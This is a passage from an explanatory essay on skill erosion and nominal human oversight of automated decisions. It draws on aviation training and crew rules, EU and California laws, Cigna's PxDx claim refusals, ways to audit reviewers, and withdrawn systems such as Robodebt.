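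The system also depends on pilots admitting mistakes. American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional breach that a pilot reports within ten days. Reporting works less well when the problem is tiredness and the employer may be at fault. In a survey of 7,200 pilots, covered in AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 37.2% said they report when they are unfit to fly, and 24.2% said they fly anyway without reporting it. More than three-quarters had experienced at least one microsleep, a brief involuntary sleep, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks.

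A pilots' association that wants stricter rules published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more eager to answer it. Still, The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) adds that only 11% said their fatigue reports had led to safety improvements. Head Topics' *European Cockpit Association to Call on Regulators to Close Loophole* cites a 2025 study in which the nearly 14% of pilots not directly employed by an airline were more reluctant to report fatigue.

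### Which flying skills lasted

Casner and colleagues put their 16 pilots in a NASA simulator of the Boeing 747-400. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different parts of the automation switched off, beside a colleague who carried out their instructions but did not point out errors or suggest solutions.

The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls had lasted well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on one of 48 occasions with the autopilot and on five of 48 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 while following the flight director and twice out of 32 without it.

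They did much worse at the thinking that manual flying requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without a significant error. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. All had learned this kind of navigation thoroughly in their early training, but none still practised it.

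Casner and colleagues also broke some instruments and disabled the warnings that would normally have alerted the crew. With a faulty altimeter, 12 pilots left their assigned altitude, although a working altimeter was available in the cockpit. When false airspeed readings appeared on every display, 15 of the 16 pilots worked out what was wrong, but 15 also slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off between 4 and 13 times.

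Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If the benefits office planted the same errors every year, caseworkers could likewise learn to catch only those.

Paying attention to the automation might help preserve some of these skills. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These correlations are rough because there were only 16 volunteers, and they don't show that mind-wandering caused the decline. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults, although their reported training makes forgetting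 the most likely explanation.

Later work makes the result on hand-flying less reassuring, because it suggests that even the skills that last longest need some regular use. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

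### Air France 447

Five years before Casner and colleagues published their paper, passengers died after the same kind of instrument failure. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. While the captain was on a rest break, one of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

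The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't make sense of the situation either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were licensed and had passed their checks. Those checks had maintained the skills they tested, but flying by hand at high altitude was not among them. French accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the co-pilots had received no training in it, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed at that height. They seem never to have acquired the skill, rather than to have lost it. They would not have learned it on routine flights, because airline pilots almost never fly by hand at cruising altitude.

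Regulators then changed the training. After another crash in 2009, near Buffalo, Congress ordered new stall training. A 2013 US rule requires airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed, and airlines had until 2019 to comply. In 2016 Europe made recovery from such upsets part of airline pilots' regular training. Even with a strong regulator and a famous disaster, the change took seven to ten years. Repeating Casner and colleagues' airspeed test on pilots who have had the new training would help show how well it works.

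### The pressure to fly with one pilot

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Forbes reports that in 2017 the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to consider whether one would be enough. One version of the idea, extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot alone during the cruise while the other slept. A more ambitious version would have a single pilot for the whole flight.

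Long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* explains that having one pilot fly alone during cruise would let airlines staff some of those flights with two. Cathay Pacific discussed reduced crews with manufacturers, but the head of Air France said they were not a priority, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023).

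EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody can currently show a solo cruise to be as safe as a cruise with two pilots. They identified several things a second pilot does that existing technology can't replace:

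- She notices when her colleague falls ill, in about 90 seconds on average according to one simulation. Sensors are less accurate, especially when somebody is only partly incapacitated.
- She catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected it only after the resting pilot came back.
- She is awake. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and if the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot may have only 15 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.
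- She can take over while her colleague goes to the toilet. The solo period in the study lasted up to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

The evidence has limits. One experiment found no effect of recent sleep on how crews performed, but it had few participants. Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge the systems manufacturers planned to use because they hadn't been given the details. They expected no savings from a solo cruise unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, so those limits help protect the size of the crew as well as its sleep.

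Air France 447 complicates the union slogan that safety starts with two, because two pilots were awake at the controls and neither recovered the aircraft. But the captain's return shows that a rested colleague may contribute little if he arrives halfway through an emergency. Crews in the European experiments also found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest period.

Pilots' unions campaigned hard throughout. *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for the American pilots' union ALPA, reports that 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting two-pilot crews. The union's president also took credit when supporters of smaller crews put no proposal to the 2025 assembly of the UN's aviation body. The unions' opposition explains why nobody could remove the second pilot quietly, but it is weak evidence about the risk of smaller crews, because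 unions would have a reason to defend the second pilot's job even if it added nothing to safety.

The regulator's position has shifted with its leadership. Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor* describes Patrick Ky, who ran EASA for ten years, as an outspoken supporter of single-pilot flying, and reports that the agency became more cautious after Florian Guillermet took over in 2024. The agency moved its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

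The two-pilot rule still stands in 2026. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns smaller crews. In September, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

However, AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June to speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology. EASA wants manufacturers to prove "smart cockpit" systems, including ones that monitor whether a pilot is alert, in aircraft that still carry two pilots. It says such a cockpit might later provide a basis for new ways of operating. A system that makes two pilots safer today could remove one of the reasons for having two. But regulators would have to openly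 approve flying with fewer pilots, and unions would fight it.

### Would the effort last in a benefits office?

Airlines have several advantages that a benefits office or hospital may lack.

| What helps airlines | Position in a benefits office or hospital | What might take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes are visible, and investigators publish the causes | Wrong refusals and missed tumours come to light one at a time, if at all | Published results of planted-error and unaided tests |
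| An outside regulator can ground a pilot or an airline | A ministry that enforces practice may also want to cut costs | An independent inspector who can suspend the system |
| Pilots share the danger with their passengers | A caseworker or doctor loses little directly when someone else suffers | No close equivalent |
| Cockpits change slowly | A supplier may update AI software several times a year | A new round of tests after each major update |
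| Simulators let pilots practise disasters safely | Staff can practise on old cases whose correct answers are known | Already available, and far cheaper than a flight simulator |
| Unions defend the second pilot | Staff may be less organised, or glad to lose the work | A legal minimum number of trained staff |

Airline flying alone can't show which of these are necessary, because all six are present at once, but comparing different skills within aviation helps a little. On a real flight, the pilots in the NASA study would have shared the danger from a navigation error as much as from clumsy handling, and the same regulator oversaw both skills. Yet they had kept their handling skills and lost much of their navigation skills. Danger and a strong regulator were evidently not enough to preserve a skill that nobody made them practise. Part of the difference comes from the skills themselves, since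 people forget procedures faster than movements.

Fatigue reporting supports the same conclusion. Tired pilots know they could die in a crash, yet a quarter of those surveyed still flew without reporting their fatigue. Sharing the risk gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect them from their managers. It also doesn't affect the executives who set training budgets, because they are usually not on the plane.

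Visible accidents seem to matter most for getting rules made and repaired, but they may not be essential for keeping rules in force. American laboratories are still subject to the legal limit, described earlier, on how many cervical smears a screener can read, even though missed cancers don't make headlines or put the screener in danger. But regulators loosened the limit's effect when machines arrived, and a cap on workload doesn't prove that screeners have kept their skill.

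This evidence suggests that the features most likely to be necessary are a specific practice requirement, a realistic test that changes over time, and an enforcer who doesn't benefit from cutting either. Benefits agencies could have all three without anything like a plane crash. The speed at which AI changes may be harder to deal with, because examiners will struggle to keep the test up to date if the software's typical mistakes change every few months. Aviation offers little experience of that.

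A proper comparison between sectors would have to measure unaided performance consistently for many years, and include sectors that let their skills lapse as well as famous successes. It would also need many cases, because six features that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, but few industries have kept suitable records. Two unusual sectors would be more informative than another safe one: a sector with hidden failures that kept its skills under binding practice rules, and a sector with spectacular accidents that lost its skills because it had no such rules.

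It may be easier to vary one feature within a single sector. A national benefits agency could give all its offices the same software and practice quota, then randomly assign half of them to outside inspection. Inspectors could suspend the software in an office whose staff failed the unaided test. The other offices would enforce the quota themselves, and an independent team would measure skills in both groups without telling managers the results. If the offices without inspectors cut their practice within a few years and their caseworkers' skills declined, that would support the lesson from aviation. If they kept up the practice for ten years, a benefits office would need much less of aviation's regulatory system than the airlines' history suggests.

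## Do laws that require human decisions keep human judgement real?

Aviation law requires pilots to practise and to pass tests showing that they can still fly. Most laws on automated decisions require much less, often only that a person takes part. A lawmaker could also require that person to be competent, to have enough time and the authority to overrule the system, or to show that their review improves the decisions. An office could meet every requirement except the last and still let most wrong decisions through.

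### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the last exception, a parliament could let software decide benefit claims.

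The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an office could have someone approve every automated decision without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities try to close it with guidance that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

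Judges can now look past the person who makes the final decision, but how often she agrees with the software is a poor guide to whether she is using her own judgement. At the error rates used earlier, the benefits office's caseworkers follow the software 95% of the time in the first month and 98.5% after five years of drift. The office seems to draw strongly on the software in both periods, but its caseworkers check it properly only in the first month.

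The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

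The Act does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it generally does not require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control. A reviewer who knows that people over-rely on software can still over-rely on it herself when she has 76 claims to get through by the evening.

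### California's rules for doctors and employers

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lets health insurers use AI while reviewing claims, but Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that a qualified health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must also have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. This is stricter than Article 22, because even a well-qualified doctor breaks the rule if she never opens the file. But the law doesn't require insurers to test whether their doctors catch the software's mistakes.

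From July 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that unions sponsored it and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

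The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), gives this reviewer some real power. If she concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. Once somebody shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer also has to prove that it complied with the law or did not primarily rely on the system.

However, the reviewer may corroborate the decision using the same data the system used. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because his scanner was idle for three hours. His manager can open the scanner log, see three idle hours and confirm the recommendation without learning that the scanner was broken. The law doesn't mention the reviewer's training or how long she should take, though CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to use a trained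 reviewer and document her work.

Legislators also weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version required employers to notify workers whenever a system assisted in the decision, but the final one requires notice only if the employer relied primarily on the system. They removed workers' right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though prosecutors can seek other remedies. A broader bill of the same name, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

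### A contract that protects the work

A union can waive SB 947 through a collective agreement that does so explicitly and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't define that phrase, so the agreement's protections could be weaker than the law's or much stronger.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, which ran until May 2026, shows that a contract can limit how employers use AI. Text that AI produced did not count as a writer's work, so a studio couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio couldn't require a writer to use AI, and it had to tell her if any material it gave her came from AI. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series.

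Writing a script is hardly a consequential decision in the sense used here, but the contract protects people's role in doing the work, whereas the laws above mostly protect their role in reviewing it. A writer who produces her own drafts stays in practice without a quota. A similar agreement at the benefits office might guarantee that a set number of caseworkers decide claims from scratch. It would still need a test of their performance, and the union would have to win it again at each negotiation.

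| Rule | Presence | Competence | Time | Authority | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | In guidance only | No | In guidance only | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An overseer, but usually not for each decision | Yes | No minimum | Yes | Oversight must be "effective", with no set measure |
| California SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | No minimum, but the reviewer must consider the records | Yes | No |
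| California SB 947 | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on the system | No | No | Yes, to block the use of a faulty output | No |
| Writers' agreement, 2023 | Yes, people write | No | Indirectly, through staffing | Writers can refuse to use AI | No |

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Even before SB 1120, California allowed only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to refuse care as medically unnecessary, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The American insurer Cigna nonetheless used a system called PxDx, in which a doctor's approval seems to have meant very little.

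The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it considered each test or procedure acceptable. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

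That doctor signed a refusal to cover a $350 vitamin D test for one patient, himself a physician. The test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal before an outside reviewer overturned it, seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In its court filings, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It does seem to be a simple matching list rather than AI that learns from data, but a doctor can sign off on the results of either without checking them.

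If the reports are accurate, PxDx is nominal oversight that executives designed, rather than the result of gradual drift. A former official said the legal department approved it. In at least one case, it did not replace a doctor's judgement, because Cigna had paid every claim for a nerve test without review before adding the test to the list. Officials expected that change to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is too little to pay for much of a doctor's time.

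No court has ruled on whether PxDx broke the law. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) names six patients. Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not handled three of their insurance claims, and the judge accepted it because the patients did not rebut it. He let other patients in the case argue that Cigna had breached its duties to patients and competed unfairly, partly because Cigna's own rules promised a doctor's assessment, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported. He dismissed everyone's legal claim for the unpaid benefits.

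Two named plaintiffs remain. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that made the system famous.

### Does a human signature make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some ban decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that most of them assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but he reviewed the evidence and concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably.

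In his view, such a policy can be worse than useless. It reassures the public that controversial systems are safe, so agencies can adopt them with less resistance. When something goes wrong, people blame the official who approved the decision instead of the managers and suppliers who chose the software. The Cigna letter fits this pattern, since a doctor's signature made a software match look like a clinical opinion.

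The usual reply is that a law can require tests of oversight instead of assuming it works, and Green partly agrees. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, then submit both for public review. The testing would have to continue after launch because, as Wu and colleagues point out, audit trails and sign-off rules depend on reviewers remaining able to use them.

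Evidence published since 2022 mostly supports Green's doubts about untested oversight. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The scenarios were invented, however, and overseers might be more careful with real applicants. The oncology team in Ehsan and colleagues' study said it had caught 23 dose breaches in a month, which suggests that skilled people can catch errors in the right conditions.

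Green also gives too little weight to how a bare requirement for a human decision can help the people affected. The patients suing Cigna can point to plan terms and a state law that promised them a doctor's judgement. Without those promises their case would be much weaker, even though the promises did not stop doctors from signing refusals in bulk. Such a requirement can therefore be worth having as grounds for a complaint, but an agency shouldn't treat it as evidence that the system is safe.

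### What an inspector could ask for

An inspector could check whether the benefits office's reviewers were exercising judgement by measuring how long they take, how often they correctly overrule the system, how many planted errors they catch, and how well they decide claims unaided. A determined manager could game each of these measurements.

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect, and very short times show that no real review took place, since nobody can weigh a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Longer times are weaker evidence, because a caseworker can leave a file open without reading it. Averages can also mislead. If she spends one second on each of 95 claims and 20 minutes on each of the other five, her average is about 61 seconds. The inspector should therefore look at the whole spread of times and at which documents she opened.

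Managers can also use the same measurement to discourage careful review. A later ProPublica investigation found that Cigna's dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they couldn't do the job properly that fast. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx refusals would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100. An inspector who finds a time log should ask whether managers use it to set a minimum or a maximum time per decision.

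Overrule rates mean little on their own. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Overrule rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

The software alone would have made 50 wrong decisions, so the first team more than halves the errors and the second nearly doubles them. If the inspector looked only at the overrule rate, a manager could satisfy her by telling staff to overturn one claim in 20, or to change a start date by a day and record it as a correction.

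To tell the teams apart, the inspector needs to know which recommendations were wrong. She could have independent judges decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answer. Counting successful appeals, which the office might prefer, could miss most of the errors. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so even if every refusal was wrong and every appeal succeeded, this method would show an error rate of just 5%. In a letter to Cigna covered by ProPublica, a member of Congress cited figures showing that about 80% of appeals against another kind of refusal succeeded. Such a high rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how many people with a good case never appealed.

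Planted errors avoid this problem, because the inspector knows the right answer in advance. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. But staff may learn to recognise the fakes. Planted claims might always arrive on a Monday or come from an address that doesn't exist, or somebody may pass round a list of them. A manager could also put her best caseworkers on duty during the test.

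The random sample helps to catch this too. If independent judges decide 2,000 claims and the system is wrong on 5% of them, the sample contains about 100 natural errors. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, then probably either they have learned to spot the test or the planted errors are too easy. In either case, the inspector should rely on the lower figure.

An office could cheat on the test that staff take without the software by sending its strongest staff, coaching them on old test papers, or holding the test in a quiet week. The inspector can prevent some of this by drawing names at random from everyone who signed a decision in the previous month and bringing her own cases. Cheating on the first test is harder to detect. If that test is unusually difficult, or staff make little effort, the low baseline will hide a later decline.

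A good unaided score doesn't show that people use their skill. Cigna's doctors were licensed, and many of them might have passed an unaided test on the same cases they refused in bulk. An inspector would have found the problem by checking the time log or planting a few errors. Conversely, staff can spend half an hour on every file but no longer know what to look for. The inspector therefore needs all four measurements from the same people over the same months.

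She also needs old results to compare with the new ones. The AI Act requires an organisation to keep the logs from a high-risk system for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. If the benefits office keeps them for only six months, an inspector who arrives in the fifth year will have no logs from the first month.

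## What happened when deployments were ended

An inspector who finds that nobody really reviews an office's decisions may want the office to stop using the software. The staff would then have to do the work themselves. Few institutions have found out whether their staff can, though an accounting firm in Northern Europe did by accident.

### The accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm of nearly 1,000 employees that does other companies' accounting. The researchers went there in 2016 to ask about automation in general and met accountants struggling with a task that software had done for them for seven years.

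The task was accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, machines and cars. When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over the years it is used, a practice called depreciation. In the firm's country, a company may report one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another for tax, so someone has to track the difference each year. If nobody does, the difference grows and becomes hard to trace.

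In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program for this. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, tracked the differences and filled in the tax form. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed.

The program was so reliable that accountants stopped checking it. The tax office used to query their reports often, but now it rarely did. When a query arrived, one accountant pasted the program's suggested answer into her reply. The program could show the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at it.

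The firm made some effort to maintain skills. It sent one accountant to outside training and had her teach the others, but one colleague recalled tuning out because the software already handled the rules. Nobody tested what the accountants knew. Two of them had joined around when the software arrived, so they had never learned the harder parts of the job. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they had gradually stopped understanding them without anyone deciding that they should.

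In 2015 senior managers withdrew the program because they wanted the whole company to use one accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. Neither the managers nor the accountants realised how much the old program had been doing, and the accountants couldn't say which functions they would need. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that the company left out what people had called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

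The accountant who had attended the training left soon after the switch. Some months later, clients and tax officials began asking why the figures in the balance sheets didn't match. The accountants had not allocated the differences, because they hadn't known anyone needed to. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports. Meanwhile, the accountants opened old client records in a leftover copy of the program and worked backwards from its figures. They studied the tax rules and wrote manuals for one another, and managers required them to take outside courses. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

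This evidence comes from interviews, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves. Nobody measured their skills before, during or after the program's use, and neither paper gives the total cost of recovery. The firm also had advantages that another institution might lack. The supplier was still in business and willing to help, the old records were available, and the head of the unit still knew how to do the work.

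The accountants' manager said he could "never undervalue the importance of know-how", but he also thought profit margins were too thin to do this work by hand. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system.

### Robodebt: from a prompt to a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more harm, though its staff had less time to lose their skills. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings benefit recipients declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, a person investigated. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to an account of the official inquiry by barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that an officer would ask the employer for the dates when the recipient had earned the money.

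Those dates matter because Australia assesses these benefits by the fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His income for the year is A$26,000. If the department spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, he seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight he was unemployed. The department concludes that he claimed too much, although he declared every payment correctly.

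Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. It removed the step in which an officer called the employer. If recipients didn't provide other evidence that the department accepted, the system automatically averaged their income and raised a debt. The Royal Commission into the scheme later found that the department had aimed "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement", which was critical to its predicted savings. Recipients now had to prove that they didn't owe the money, in some cases with payslips from as far back as 2010.

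Ministers put the scheme in the budget and officials chose to remove the human check, so the replacement was deliberate. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether assistance drifts into replacement, but it shows how long a government can keep a harmful system running after people have pointed out the fault.

### Five years of warnings

In November 2014, before the pilot began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ reported that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to the Department of Human Services at the time. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, published a report on it. Officials still kept the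 scheme going. The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry heard they had ignored serious questions about whether it was legal.

Legal action finally stopped Robodebt. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. The government settled a class action in 2020. In its final report of July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that despair over the debts had led some recipients to take their own lives.

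The scheme raised roughly 794,000 debts, totalling A$1.76 billion, against about 526,000 people, according to SBS. That is an average of about A$3,350 per person. The first compensation payments, made to around 400,000 people in 2022, were much smaller. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

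The claimants' lawyers sought more compensation after the Royal Commission reported. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments.

| Item | Amount (A$ million) |
|---|---|
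| Costs to government agencies | 971 |
| Compensation in the first settlement | 112 |
| Compensation in the second settlement | 475 |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | Up to 73.5 |
| **Total** | **Up to about 1,630** |

The table leaves out refunds and cancelled debts, because people had never owed that money. It also leaves out the inquiry, which had a budget of about A$30 million. If the items don't overlap, Robodebt cost more than the A$1.5 billion that the government had hoped to save over five years from the whole package of measures that included it.

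The consequences continued long after the scheme ended. In March 2026, more than six years after the government abandoned averaging, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on an investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission.

### What Robodebt shows about AI

The Royal Commission described Robodebt as "a system of business rules" that could do only what its programmers had specified, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It did not use AI in the modern sense. A modern language model could read a bank statement and might detect that a man's wages stopped in June, so better technology might have avoided this particular mistake.

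A much better system wouldn't have removed the other causes, and an agency using one could still make the same two mistakes. The government was counting on savings that depended on having fewer people check the results, and recipients had to disprove debts that officials no longer examined.

AI could also make such a scheme harder to stop. Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, so their lawyers could challenge it once on behalf of all of them. If an AI system made a different kind of mistake in each case, a class action would be harder to bring. The government might also fix a few faults and argue that it had solved the problem.

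Robodebt was easy to end in one respect, because the government could stop raising debts this way without replacing the system's output. At the earlier rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed about 40 years to check 794,000 cases. By contrast, a benefits office that receives 100,000 claims a year still has to decide them after it switches off its software.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

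Robodebt is one of 61 cases in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of how governments withdraw automated systems. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab looked for systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents, then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

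Only 31 of the 61 systems had been in full use. Public bodies dropped 12 more during development or after a pilot. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Most systems had more than one recorded reason for cancellation.

| Reason for cancellation | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
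| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The list of reasons does not include lost human capability. Even if it explained all five of the "other" cases, it would account for only 8% of the total. This doesn't show that staff had kept their skills, because Redden and colleagues built their categories from the reasons they found in public sources, and the news rarely covers a gradual loss of skill. Public bodies also banned or dropped some systems before using them, so staff could not have lost skills to those systems.

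The study also can't show how often institutions are unable to withdraw a system, because it includes only institutions that withdrew one. An agency that wanted to cancel its system but no longer had anyone to do the work would not appear in the study.

Several cases show other obstacles to withdrawal. Indiana automated its welfare system under a contract with IBM, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. IBM still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two fought a long, expensive court battle. For two years, Michigan used a fraud detection system that falsely accused thousands of unemployed people. The state stopped using it under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, and in 2017 the legislature passed a law requiring manual fraud checks.

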